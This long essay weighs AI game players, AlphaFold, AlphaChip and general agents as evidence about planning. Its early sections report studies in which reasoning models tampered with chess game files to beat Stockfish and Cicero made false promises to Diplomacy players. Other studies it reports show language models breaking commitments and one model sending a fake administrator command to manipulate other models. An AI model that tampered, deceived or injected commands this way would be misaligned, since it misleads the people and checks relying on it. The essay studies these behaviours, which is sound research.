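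Some attempts altered the files that ran the game. In others, the model used Stockfish to choose its moves, which amounts to acquiring a resource. In one losing position, o1-preview wrote that its task was to win and "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then changed the stored position so heavily in its favor that Stockfish resigned.

The percentages are rough. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, told TIME that companies adjust their models without announcing it, so the same test might give different results later. Early trials of o1-preview produced higher rates. The rates then fell, possibly because OpenAI had tightened the model's safeguards, and Palisade left the early figures out. R1 may have done worse than it could have because heavy demand on DeepSeek's servers left it less time to compute.

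Critics objected more to the word "cheating" than to the numbers. The biologist Carl Bergstrom, quoted by López in *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess*, said the model had solved its task with the moves available to it, which included rewriting the board. The models were told to win and encouraged to look around the computer, but they were not told to keep to the rules. Editing positions is also a routine part of testing chess engines and isn't considered cheating there.

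This objection is partly right, because the study is weak evidence about what a model would do if clearly told to play fairly. But specification gaming does not require bad faith, and most of the models given the same task did not tamper with the game unless the researchers hinted at doing so.

### A test with a fair way to win

The models in Palisade's experiment could only lose or tamper. The researchers Gerson and Aditya adapted the experiment for OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and added a legitimate way to win by offering hints that gave the best move. They used chess and a larger version of tic-tac-toe, played on a 6-by-6 board where four in a row wins. A win earned 10 points, and a draw or loss lost 1. Each hint also deducted points, and the researchers varied how many. If a hint deducts 7 points, a win with one hint leaves 3. If it deducts 11, the win leaves −1, the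 same score as a loss without hints.

All three models bought hints when each took only a few points, and tampered more as that number rose. At 11 points they almost never bought one. Gemini 3 Pro was the most inclined to tamper instead of buying a hint, and GPT-5 the least. There were only 20 runs at each point level, but the models ranked in the same order in both games. Several weaker models often bought hints even at 11 points, so their choices did not depend on the score at all.

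Tampering carried no penalty, so a model that was only maximizing points should never have given up points for a hint. Something else discouraged tampering, and Gerson and Aditya suggest it may have been a bias against cheating. When they removed the hint option, each model tampered either almost always or almost never. A test that offers only defeat or tampering can therefore hide how strongly a model prefers one to the other.

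In tic-tac-toe, o3 and GPT-5 tampered more often after losing a practice game than after winning one, but merely telling o3 that it had lost had little effect. Small changes in wording also affected the results, because only some prompts led the models to read the game's code and find its weaknesses.

### How Cicero ties messages to plans

In Diplomacy, players can act beyond the board by talking to each other. Seven players, each controlling a European power on the eve of the First World War, compete for territories called supply centers. Each turn, they negotiate privately in pairs and then submit their orders simultaneously. One player's army can support another's attack, so allies are valuable, but promises are not binding.

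*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, a program that Meta built to play Diplomacy with people in ordinary English. Self-play like AlphaZero's was not enough. An earlier program that was superhuman at two-player versions of Diplomacy did badly in games with several people, because it had learned to play in a way that clashed with what human allies expect.

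Cicero has a planning module and a dialogue model. The planner starts from a network that has learned to imitate human players. Given the board and the conversation so far, this network assigns a probability to each set of orders a player might give. Call these probabilities τ. People also look after their own interests, so the planner predicts that each player will follow the policy π that maximizes

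u(π) − λ D(π‖τ)

Here u is the policy's expected value to that player, D measures how far π departs from the imitation network's prediction, and λ sets the balance between them. As λ increases, the predicted policy shifts from the highest-value actions toward habitual human play. The value estimates come from self-play with a penalty for straying too far from human behavior.

After predicting the other players' moves, Cicero picks the orders a that maximize u(a) + λ log τ(a), where u(a) is the expected value of the orders and τ(a) is how likely a person would be to give them after the same conversation. Orders that contradict Cicero's messages therefore tend to have a low τ, but λ is only 0.003 at this step. Suppose values run from 0 to 1 and the conversation makes the promised orders 60 times as likely as a betrayal. The τ term then favors the promised orders by 0.003 × log 60, or about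 0.012, and Cicero breaks its promise whenever betrayal raises the expected value by more than that.

The dialogue model turns plans into messages. It receives an "intent", which consists of the orders Cicero currently plans to give and the orders it aims to get from the other player. The planner selects the latter by choosing the best ones for Cicero from those the other player might plausibly give. The model learned to write from internet text and then from 12.9 million messages in 40,408 human games. The developers labeled the training messages with the orders they implied, so that the model would learn to write messages that fit an intent.

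Several filters then discard messages that are nonsensical, contradict the intent or would lower the expected value of Cicero's plan. Cicero recalculates its plan every time it sends or receives a message and plays the latest version when the turn ends.

Cicero can therefore choose from a fixed list of legal orders and send almost any message that can be written in English. Its search covers much less, because the planner compares orders and the last filter evaluates a message only by its effect on orders in the current turn. Bakhtin and colleagues note that Cicero did not model how its messages would affect relationships over the rest of the game. So it could influence people in many ways that it could not plan.

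Cicero played 40 games in an online league in 2022 against 82 people who did not know that one of their opponents was a program. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its human opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than once. No message during the games indicated that anyone had recognized it as an AI.

Conversation may have contributed little to this success. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 games in which people filled 69 of the 168 seats and copies of Cicero took the rest. Cicero won 20 games. Chance alone would have given it about 14 wins because it held most of the seats, but it also averaged more supply centers than people did with each of the seven powers. In a separate set of 180 games between copies of Cicero, playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centers, while the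 best form of communication added about 0.2 over random messages, a difference that could be noise.

### Whether Cicero deceived people

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". A year later, Peter Park and his colleagues searched the published game records and disagreed. Park told Courthouse News they had found many examples of Cicero systematically deceiving people.

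The essay *We need to talk about Cicero* discusses a game in which Cicero, playing as France, agreed with Germany on an invasion of the North Sea. Cicero then promised England that it would help defend the area, and told Germany that England believed the promise. In another game, Cicero went offline for a while and explained its absence with an invented story about a girlfriend.

Mike Lewis, one of Cicero's developers, argued that its messages match its plans at the time, but that it sometimes changes those plans. Park and his colleagues replied that this cannot explain the North Sea case, because Cicero made its promise to England after planning the attack with Germany. The essay grants that Cicero could technically have revised its plan between each message and the next, but finds this an absurd way to think about deception. It judges deception by whether the messages and moves together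 mislead another player and leave that player worse off. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* calls Cicero honest in the sense that it tries to communicate its current intent, but points out that a program can still behave treacherously by leaving things out or changing its plan.

Cicero's design allowed false statements in several ways. Cicero could make a promise and then switch to a better plan. Its intents for later turns came from a model that imitated people, not from the planner, so a promise about next year did not describe any plan of Cicero's. In a test, the filter for messages that contradicted the intent caught only 65% of them. The girlfriend story probably came from imitation alone, since Cicero's plans consisted of military orders and human players wrote its training messages.

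The North Sea messages are harder to explain innocently. Cicero could have changed its plans quickly, or the filter could have failed, and it is impossible to tell which from the messages alone. In either case, England received a false assurance that helped its enemies. "Largely honest" fairly describes how the developers tried to build Cicero, but a partner who relied on that description could be misled.

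Wongkamjan and colleagues measured how often this happened in their own games by using software to compare the moves players promised with the orders they gave. Cicero broke a commitment in 0.76% of its messages to people, while people did so in 1.5% of their messages to one another. These rates are uncertain because only about half of the cases the software flagged were genuine, and it could not detect the betrayal of a general alliance. People nevertheless marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, twice the rate for messages from other people. Cicero persuaded people to change their orders in about 11% of its attempts, compared with 21% of attempts by humans.

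### Diplomacy with general language models

Later systems dropped the specially built planner. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) let ordinary language models with no special training for the game play from a written description of the board and a list of the legal moves. The models could write any message, but the game accepted only legal orders.

The researchers tracked the promises of four models over eight games each, using another language model as the judge. The models broke between 35% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51% (Kimi K2) of their promises. These figures are not comparable with Cicero's 0.76%, which is a share of all messages rather than of promises.

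Some of the broken promises may have been mistakes. The models most often broke promises to attack or to support another player's units, and support orders were also among those they had the most trouble writing correctly. They kept promises to stay neutral much more often, and these usually require only leaving another player alone.

A message can also exploit the software that reads it. In one experiment, researchers told a model to include a fake administrator command in its messages to other models. This improved the recipients' attitude toward the sender in 31% of cases, compared with 11% for ordinary lies. The sender was following instructions, so the result is weak evidence of what models do unprompted. But it shows that a player can attack other models through a game's messages even when every order on the board is legal.

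Broken promises also appear in much simpler games. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), language models announced their actions before choosing them, and on average they departed from their announcements 56.6% of the time. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), each of three models kept nearly all of its commitments in some games and broke nearly all of them in others. When a model broke a commitment, it had usually described the deviation in its private plan. A model can deceive in this way without access to a computer, as long as it can make promises and is free to break them.

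Changing the rules can take that freedom away. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* gave Diplomacy programs a fixed protocol for agreeing on binding contracts instead of free conversation. A player bound by a contract cannot promise one move and play another, even when breaking the promise would help it.

### Action space, knowledge and training

The systems differ in several ways at once:

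| System | Permitted outputs | Knowledge of the world | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Legal moves | None | Legal play only |
| Models in Palisade's chess study | Any command on the computer | Broad | Two of seven attempted specification gaming without hints |
| Cicero | Legal orders and English messages | Broad text training, but a planner limited to the game | Some false promises |
| Models tested by Duffy and colleagues | Legal orders and English messages | Broad | 35% to 51% of promises broken |

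Tampering requires both a wide action space and knowledge of what the actions do. If someone connected AlphaZero to a command line, its network would still contain no information about what commands do. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), general language models played chess through a program that accepted only three requests: show the board, list the legal moves and make a move. Such a model may contain a great deal of knowledge about computers, but no permitted action would let it use that knowledge against its opponent.

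Access and knowledge together don't explain Palisade's results. All seven models could type commands and knew about computers, yet only o1-preview and R1 attempted specification gaming without hints. Palisade Research's original hypothesis, given in *Help keep AI under human control*, was that reinforcement learning makes reasoning models pursue goals more relentlessly. That fits o1-preview and R1, but o1 and o3-mini were also reasoning models and did not tamper. Later safety training or a specific fix could account for the difference.

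*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) provides better evidence about training. It compares four pairs of open models. In each pair, the second model is the first after further training that included reinforcement learning on reasoning. Both models attempted the same eight tasks with the same permitted actions. The further training raised the rate of specification gaming by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% on coding tasks and 43% on the others, perhaps because much of the training consisted of coding problems.

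This comes close to changing only the training, but the training also made the models more capable. Some earlier models could not get far enough in the harder tasks to exploit them. A higher rate of exploitation may therefore partly reflect greater skill rather than greater inclination.

Specification gaming can also occur in a narrow action space. In one of the eight tasks, the model answered a multiple-choice question after learning that the grader would give the most points for a particular wrong answer. This task had one of the highest rates of gaming across the models tested, even though they could only choose from the listed answers. A narrow action space limits what gaming can affect, but it doesn't prevent errors in the grader.

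*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of surprising behavior from across machine learning. They argue that the process that led AlphaGo to moves no human expert would have played also produces exploits when the goal or the constraints leave room for them. On this account, AlphaZero stayed within the rules because its designers left no room for exploits, not because its search was weaker.

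No study has changed the action space, the knowledge or the training on its own. AlphaZero and o1-preview also differ in how well they play chess, and a program that can win legally has less to gain from tampering. The hint experiment comes closest to isolating the action space because Gerson and Aditya ran the same models with and without a fair way to win, but adding the hint also changed the instructions. A cleaner test would give one model the same prompt and opponent twice, once with full access to the computer and once with only legal moves.

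The chess study does fit one part of Yudkowsky's argument. If a model cannot find legal moves that beat Stockfish, it can win only by going outside the rules, and a wide action space contains some ways to do so. But chess did not require these strategies. The models turned to them because they played too badly to win on the board, whereas AlphaZero had beaten earlier versions of Stockfish with legal moves alone.

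## AlphaFold: predicting protein structures without choosing actions

AlphaFold takes a description of a protein and predicts the positions of its atoms. Unlike AlphaZero, which chooses moves, and Cicero, which chooses orders and messages, AlphaFold chooses no actions, so it is a more direct test than any game program of whether hard problems require planning.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of 20 common kinds. Biologists call each link a residue. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Reading the order of the amino acids is easy, but finding the shape in a laboratory takes months or years. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) reported that around 100,000 proteins had known structures, compared with billions of known sequences. Researchers had been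 trying to predict the shape from the sequence for more than 50 years.

Some of them simulated the physical forces between atoms, which took too much computation even for moderate-sized proteins. Others used evidence from evolution. Related proteins tend to keep roughly the same shape as their sequences diverge, and residues that touch tend to change together. Suppose residue 12 has a positive charge that attracts a negative charge on residue 80. If the charges are swapped in some species, the two residues are probably neighbors in the folded protein, even though 67 others lie between them along the chain.

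### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2, which Jumper and colleagues describe, starts with a database search. Standard programs find relatives of the protein and line up their sequences in a table called a multiple sequence alignment, with a row for each sequence and a column for each position in the chain. They also fetch the known structures of a few relatives, if any exist, to use as templates.

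The neural network works on this table and on a second one, which has an entry for every pair of residues. A stack of 48 blocks, called Evoformers, repeatedly updates both tables. To update the entry for residues i and j, a block combines columns i and j of the alignment in every row and sums the results, so residues that change together affect the total. It also checks pairs against each other in triangles. If residue A is 5 ångströms from B (an ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a meter) and B is 6 Å from C, then A and C cannot be more than 11 Å apart. The pair table also affects how the network processes the alignment.

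A structure module then builds the shape. It treats each residue as a free-floating rigid piece, and all the pieces start at the same point, facing the same way. Guided by the pair table, the module moves and turns them over several rounds. The bonds between neighboring residues can break during this process, so the module can refine every part of the protein at once. A conventional physics program repairs any impossible geometry at the end, but this does not make the prediction more accurate.

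The network then runs again with its own output as an extra input, a step called recycling. Four passes through 48 blocks give 192 intermediate stages, and Jumper and colleagues displayed the structure implied at each one. For the protein LmrP, the right shape appeared within the first few layers. For ORF8, from the virus that causes COVID-19, the network kept rearranging parts of the chain through nearly its full depth.

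Training compares each prediction with a structure measured in a laboratory. Let xᵢ be the predicted position of atom i and Tₖ the predicted position and orientation of residue k, with stars marking the true values. The main part of the loss is the average, over all k and i, of

min(‖Tₖ⁻¹xᵢ − T\*ₖ⁻¹x\*ᵢ‖, d)

Here Tₖ⁻¹xᵢ is the location of atom i as seen from residue k. The formula lines up the predicted and true proteins at one residue, measures how far each predicted atom is from its true position, and repeats this for every residue. Errors larger than d count as d. Because the comparison uses each residue's orientation, it also distinguishes a protein from its mirror image.

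The developers first trained a network mainly on protein structures determined in the laboratory. They used it to predict structures for about 350,000 more sequences, kept the confident predictions, and trained a new network from scratch on these and the laboratory structures. Predictions made up three quarters of the new network's training examples.

AlphaFold also estimates its own accuracy. For each residue, a score called pLDDT estimates the accuracy of the distances to nearby residues. Another score, pTM, estimates the accuracy of the overall shape. On 10,795 protein chains that were not in the training data, the correlation with true accuracy was 0.76 for pLDDT and 0.85 for pTM. Five separately trained networks each make a prediction, and AlphaFold keeps the one with the highest confidence, which is the closest it comes to comparing complete candidate answers.

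### Blind tests from 2020 to 2026

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, or CASP, has tested such programs every two years since 1994. Its organizers release the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have just solved, or are about to solve, but have not published. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, participants typically have three weeks to respond, and most targets are harder than a random structure from the public archive. The main score is

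GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

where P₁ is the percentage of residues within 1 Å of their true position, P₂ the percentage within 2 Å, and so on, as *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* explains. A prediction with 70%, 90%, 98% and 100% at the four distances scores 89.5.

AlphaFold 2 entered CASP14 in 2020 and had a median score of 92.4, in the range of experimental structures. Its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best method's was 2.8 Å. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* reports that it usually scored above 80 even on the hardest targets, where the runners-up scored below 60. Nick Grishin, one of the assessors, said during the contest that the group was either "close to solving the folding problem or they cheated somehow". By the end, CASP's co-founder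 John Moult concluded that the problem was solved for single protein chains.

AlphaFold 2 could not have achieved these scores by memorizing answers, because the structures were not yet public. But its accuracy dropped sharply for proteins with fewer than about 30 related sequences, and it did worse on chains that get their shape mainly from contact with non-identical chains.

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Many groups used it in that year's contest, CASP16, and *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that no target's overall fold was missed. Shapes that a chain takes on only beside another chain remained difficult to predict.

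AlphaFold 3 now has strong competitors. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of DeepMind, announced a system with more than twice AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a difficult test of how proteins bind small molecules. In May the research organization Biohub (2026) released ESMFold2, which builds on a language model trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences. At CASP17 in Rome in November, a team from Nankai University and the supercomputing center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single chains. According to 毛 and 杨 (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, the team's program runs several prediction engines in parallel and selects among their candidate structures, so it searches only through structures.

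### A score that ignores consequences

In Yudkowsky's account of problem-solving, an output x is scored by its result in the world, S(R(x)). AlphaFold's training has no R, because the loss compares the predicted coordinates directly with the measured ones. Nothing that happens after the prediction affects the score. If a false structure led biologists to buy DeepMind more computers, it would still score as badly as any other structure with the same errors.

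AlphaZero's moves determined which positions it faced next, so it had to consider what would follow from them. AlphaFold takes no actions that affect what data it receives. It does not request experiments and cannot obtain more sequences when an alignment contains few. Its long rearrangement of the protein ORF8 looks like a search, and Jumper and colleagues call it one, but it was rearranging only parts of a protein. Nobody has fully decoded the network's weights, but its inputs describe only sequences and structures, and nothing in its training encouraged it to represent laboratories or people.

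AlphaFold is therefore a better counterexample to the strict version of the claim than AlphaZero, which plans within its game. Predicting protein structures was also hard in the sense that experts had failed to solve the problem for decades. Defenders of the threshold version can answer that they never meant this kind of problem, since Gillen and Barnett define a hard task in terms of sequences of actions, and AlphaFold's task involves none. This answer is consistent, but it means their argument does not cover every problem that experts have failed to solve for decades.

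### Where the training data came from

AlphaFold's developers relied on protein structures that laboratories around the world had solved over decades and deposited in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. If each of the 100,000 proteins with known structures took six months, solving them all took 50,000 years of work. That work required open-ended planning, because the experimenters had to choose proteins, raise money and change their approach when a method failed.

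The experimenters supplied a large set of examples with correct answers, which made it possible to score predictions automatically. They were not planning how to predict structures, however, and their work did not settle the answers for new proteins. The tic-tac-toe table had to cover every position, whereas the archive covers a tiny fraction of known sequences and AlphaFold had to generalize to the rest. A prediction for a protein that nobody has measured can't be scored against a measured structure, so users have to rely on AlphaFold's confidence estimates until somebody does the experiment.

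Evolution supplied much of the remaining information. The largest sequence collection AlphaFold uses holds about 2.2 billion sequences in 66 million families. Each natural sequence is roughly a record of a protein version that an organism survived with. When Jumper and colleagues removed two databases that include sequences from soil, seawater and other environments, the average CASP14 score fell by 6.1 points. Scores for most targets barely changed, but a few fell by more than 20 points.

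CASP gave researchers a test that they could not pass by fitting their programs to known answers. *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* describes slow progress from the mid-1990s to 2016, when programs still could not predict the structures of difficult proteins, and large improvements in 2018 and 2020. The first AlphaFold won the hardest category in 2018. *Before and after AlphaFold2* explains that this version predicted the distances between residues and then adjusted a structure to fit them. After AlphaFold 2's success, *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* described an academic group's network that used related ideas and came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. DeepMind's design mattered a great deal, but the data and the test were available to everyone.

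There is no comparable archive of 100,000 diseases matched with their cures for a program to learn from, and no contest can score a proposed cure in three weeks.

### Whether natural proteins were ever hard to predict

Computer scientists have proved that protein folding is NP-hard in standard simplified models. In one such model, the protein is a string of beads on a grid, and the problem is to find the arrangement with the lowest energy. No known method does this efficiently for every possible string, and one that did would also yield efficient methods for a huge range of other problems. This doesn't rule out AlphaFold's success, because the result only applies to methods that must work for every possible string.

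But NP-hardness concerns the worst case. It means that no efficient method can solve the problem for every string (unless all those other problems are easy too), and it doesn't imply that the hard strings are common. They are probably rare in living things, because natural selection tends to remove them. If the best shape for a sequence is extremely hard to find, a real chain of atoms will probably get stuck before reaching it, and a protein that doesn't fold reliably is of little use to a cell. The theorems therefore don't show whether the proteins in a human body are hard to predict.

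Yudkowsky has argued several times that AI's success on protein folding was predictable. Proteins fold reliably, and evolution has repeatedly found working sequences, so the underlying physics must be fairly regular. With enough data and computing power, machine learning should be able to learn which shape goes with which sequence.

The last step is open to objection. Evolution had billions of years and a vast number of organisms to work with, so its success puts no limit on how much computation or data a learning program would need. Natural proteins may instead be predictable because they are so repetitive. They fall into a few thousand families of folds and reuse many of the same parts, and public databases sample them well. On this view, AlphaFold's training was an enormous amount of preparation for a much smaller problem than folding in general.

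The objection is right that evolution's success did not guarantee AlphaFold's. Yudkowsky's argument is better supported by the fact that each individual protein folds quickly and without any database. Some short physical process leads from sequence to shape, although that does not mean a network could learn it from 100,000 examples. The objection would go too far if it implied that programs trained on natural proteins must fail on all others. Protein designers now use structure predictors to choose among proteins that no organism has made, and many of their choices work in the laboratory. But they choose designs that the predictors rate highly, so these successes don't show how well the predictors work on arbitrary sequences.

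If Yudkowsky is right, he can consistently say that protein folding was always below the threshold. Anyone who says this should also be able to say which unsolved problems are below it. Two plausible signs that a problem is below the threshold are reliable behavior in nature and plentiful examples, neither of which depends on how long human experts have struggled with it.

### From a structure to a medicine

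Knowing a protein's structure answers one early question in drug development. Researchers also have to find out which protein to target, make a molecule that affects it, check that the molecule reaches the right tissue without doing harm, and then test it in people. Even a perfect structure of a tumor protein would leave most of the cancer-curing plan in Raemon's dialogue to be worked out.

AlphaFold has made it much easier for researchers to learn a protein's likely structure early in a project. Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* offers more than 260 million predicted structures for free. Laboratories also use predictions to interpret X-ray and electron-microscope data, which helps them solve some structures faster.

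Related programs can now also design new proteins. Researchers at the University of Washington designed antibodies from scratch and used an electron microscope to examine five of them attached to their targets. Four matched the computer's predictions, according to the Institute for Protein Design's *Teaching AI to build antibodies from scratch*. The institute's team believes computational design could greatly shorten antibody development.

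All these results come from computers and laboratories, and only clinical trials can establish whether patients get better medicines or get them sooner. Faster design may also leave much of the delay in place. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) says that many aspects of speeding up drug development have more to do with policy and operational bottlenecks than with science. So a critic who hopes that AI will cure diseases "the way AlphaFold folded proteins" is comparing the whole process of developing a drug with one of its steps.

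### General agents that use protein tools

Someone still has to decide which tools to run and what to do with the results. In 2026 Anthropic gave this work to its general model, Claude, which had to design minibinders, small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target. Designing them normally takes a specialist weeks or months per target, much of it spent moving designs from one program to the next.

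Claude had 24 or 48 hours per session, and up to 12,500 hours on high-end AI chips when it worked on all the targets together. It could use the internet, Gmail, Slack and Google Drive, and start any number of copies of itself. It chose where on each target to attach a protein, ran specialist programs to generate shapes and sequences, and used structure predictors to screen the results. Staff approved requests for things like network access but gave no scientific guidance after the start. Two outside companies then made and tested the proteins.

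Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound to their targets, and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one design that worked. The success rate ranged from 22% to 35% depending on the setup, compared with 10% to 15% in typical projects. For the protein RBX1, 40% of one Claude model's designs worked, compared with 3.7% of those entered in an earlier public competition. None of the 90 designs for maltose-binding protein, which has a smooth surface that is hard to bind, was confirmed to work.

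How much Claude contributed to this is disputed. Its instructions ran to about 30,000 tokens (word fragments). *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) notes that they specified no attachment site, starting shape or sequence for any target. But they did contain detailed advice on how to run a project, including which tools to use, which scores to trust and which failures to expect, according to *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* (Horsman, 2026). *Anthropic has not solved the peptide-binder design problem* (Wilke, 2026) attributes the high success rate mainly to scoring designs with ESMFold2, which the instructions already specified. If so, people made the most important decision, a narrow system did the most important calculation, and Claude coordinated the work.

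Coordination is still planning, and Claude did it with a far wider action space than AlphaFold's. None of the design steps Anthropic describes needed email or Slack, so a more restricted agent could probably have done the same work. Claude has also improved the tools themselves. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that Claude made more than 30 open-source biology models run about four times as fast on average, in just under four weeks.

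Other work also uses language models to design proteins. 机器之心's *语言模型推理折叠蛋白质* (2026) mentions a research team that used Claude to design an antibody against food allergies. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described models that design proteins by reasoning and writing code. In one experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small binders, and specialist models then supplied the sequences and chose which designs to test. 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) reports that 35 of the 322 designs succeeded, or 10.9%, compared with 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialist design program. The figures come from separate experiments, so the comparison is rough.

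General agents find it harder to predict structures without specialist tools. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested 12 agents on CASP16 proteins without letting them use other neural networks. The best, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged a GDT_TS of 56.9 with access to sequence and structure databases and 24.1 without it. With the databases, agents scored nearly as high as AlphaFold 3 on proteins with a close template, but averaged less than half its score where a search found no template.

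Even these scores may partly reflect specialized training. *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale* (Tu, 2026) found that the latest Claude models can predict the next amino acid in little-studied proteins, including some first published after the models' training ended. They fail when the sequence is shuffled, and the GPT models tested showed no such ability. *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* (Ouyang) argues from tests of an earlier Claude model that general models fold proteins by relying on remembered biology. A general agent may therefore contain something like a narrow protein model in its weights.

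For structure prediction, the narrow system came years before a general one. If folding is among the hardest useful problems, this counts against the practical version. Yann LeCun and colleagues cite AlphaFold in arguing for specialized AI, and Zheng's results support them on this task. Running a whole design project is closer to the work Bensinger had in mind when he predicted that general reasoners would come first. Yet people were designing binders with narrow tools before Claude did, so a general AI planner was useful for the job but not necessary.

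## Placing circuit blocks on chips with reinforcement learning

In 2020 Google described a system that learns to lay out parts of computer chips. AlphaFold learned from correct answers that laboratories had measured, but nobody has correct answers for the layout of a new chip, so Google's system learns from a score alone, as AlphaZero learned from the results of its games. Google later named the system AlphaChip and says that several generations of its AI processors contain layouts it produced. Researchers still disagree about whether AlphaChip beats human engineers, or even a method from the 1980s.

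### Chip layout as a game

A chip consists of dozens of blocks, such as a memory controller or a unit that does arithmetic. Each block has a netlist, a list of its components and the wires between them. Most components are standard cells, tiny logic gates that number in the millions. Up to a few hundred are macros, much larger components that usually hold memory. Floorplanning means deciding where the components go so that the finished chip is fast and small and uses little power. Macros are the difficult part because they take up space that other components and wires need, whereas software can treat standard cells as points.

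Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues presented Google's system in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (*Nature*, 2021). They describe how engineers place the macros by hand, wait up to 72 hours for commercial software to evaluate the result, and repeat the process for months. There are more than 10^2,500 ways to place 1,000 clusters of components on a grid of 1,000 cells, compared with about 10^360 positions in Go.

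AlphaChip treats the netlist as a graph. The nodes are macros and clusters of standard cells, and the edges are the connections between them. A neural network repeatedly updates its description of each edge from the two nodes it joins, and its description of each node by averaging the descriptions of its edges. The description of a macro therefore reflects what it connects to, both directly and indirectly.

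The macros then go onto a grid one at a time, starting with the largest. The network gives a probability for every grid cell, and the program rules out cells where the macro would overlap another or make the area too dense. After the last macro, a simpler program spreads out the clusters of standard cells by treating the wires as springs. Only then does AlphaChip receive its reward,

R = −(wire length) − 0.01 × congestion − 0.01 × density

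The length of a wire is the width plus the height of the smallest rectangle that contains its ends. Congestion measures how full the wiring space is in the busiest tenth of the grid, and density measures how tightly the components are packed.

AlphaChip doesn't use tree search. It completes a layout, receives a score, adjusts its weights and starts again, many thousands of times. Mirhoseini and colleagues note that the problem isn't sequential, and that they treated it as a sequence to make the constraints easier to enforce. AlphaChip needs to look ahead only to leave room for later components, and it learned to do this.

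It can also apply what it learned on one chip to another. For the *Nature* results, it first trained for 48 hours on 20 blocks from Google's AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and then for up to six hours on each new block. Much of the later dispute concerns the first stage, called pre-training.

### A reward that stands in for the finished chip

Engineers ultimately care about speed, power and area. Commercial software can estimate these, but too slowly to score the tens of thousands of examples that reinforcement learning needs, so AlphaChip learns from a proxy that a computer can calculate in milliseconds. Mirhoseini and colleagues chose wire length as the proxy partly because it correlates with power and speed.

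A small invented example shows how the proxy can mislead. A processor is fixed in place, with two free spaces for memories. One space is one cell to its left, and the other is four cells to its right. Memory M connects to the processor by six wires and memory N by four. The memories are the same size, so density is the same in both arrangements, and the busiest stretch of wiring carries six wires either way. In this example, congestion and density are each set to 0.5, and wire length is divided by 40 to put it on a similar scale.

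Suppose a signal takes 100 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) to cross one cell. Signals from M can travel for up to 450 picoseconds without causing a delay. Signals from N must also pass through many gates, so they have only 250 picoseconds for travel if the clock is to tick every 1,000.

| | Layout A: M near, N far | Layout B: N near, M far |
|---|---|---|
| Total wire length | 6 × 1 + 4 × 4 = 22 | 6 × 4 + 4 × 1 = 28 |
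| Proxy cost (−R) | 0.55 + 0.005 + 0.005 = 0.56 | 0.70 + 0.005 + 0.005 = 0.71 |
| Travel time from N (limit 250) | 400, so 150 late | 100 |
| Travel time from M (limit 450) | 100 | 400 |
| Fastest clock | 0.87 GHz | 1 GHz |

AlphaChip's reward is higher for layout A, but layout B makes the faster chip. Engineers could speed up N's signals in A by adding stronger gates. If the wires use 1 milliwatt per cell of length and the extra gates use 10 milliwatts in total, A uses 32 milliwatts and B uses 28, and A is also larger. The proxy reward ranks the layouts wrongly because it counts every wire equally, while the chip's speed depends on the few signals that have the least time to spare.

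### Google's results and use of the system

Mirhoseini and colleagues wrote that in under six hours AlphaChip produced layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". They compared its layouts for five TPU blocks outside its training set with layouts that Google's engineers had made for the previous TPU and with layouts from RePlAce, an academic program. A commercial tool placed the standard cells and measured the results.

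*BBOPlace-Bench* (2025) defines two common measures of timing. Worst negative slack is how late the latest signal is, and total negative slack is the combined lateness of all paths that miss their limits. AlphaChip did better than the engineers on worst slack in all five blocks but on total slack in only two. It used less area in four blocks, and less power and less wire in three. Its largest gain was a 16% smaller area in one block, and most other differences in area and power were a few percent or less. These figures support "comparable" better than "superior". RePlAce did worse, and three of its five layouts were unusable.

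Mirhoseini and colleagues also compared AlphaChip with simulated annealing, which dates from the early 1980s. Annealing makes random changes to a layout, such as swapping two macros. It keeps every improvement and sometimes accepts a worse layout, though less often as time goes on. The researchers gave it 80 runs of 18 hours, and its layouts still had 14.4% more wire and 24.1% more congestion on average than AlphaChip's. Yet their production process for the TPU used annealing to refine AlphaChip's layouts, mainly by flipping macros, which shortened the wires by a further 1%. They later replaced this step with a faster one.

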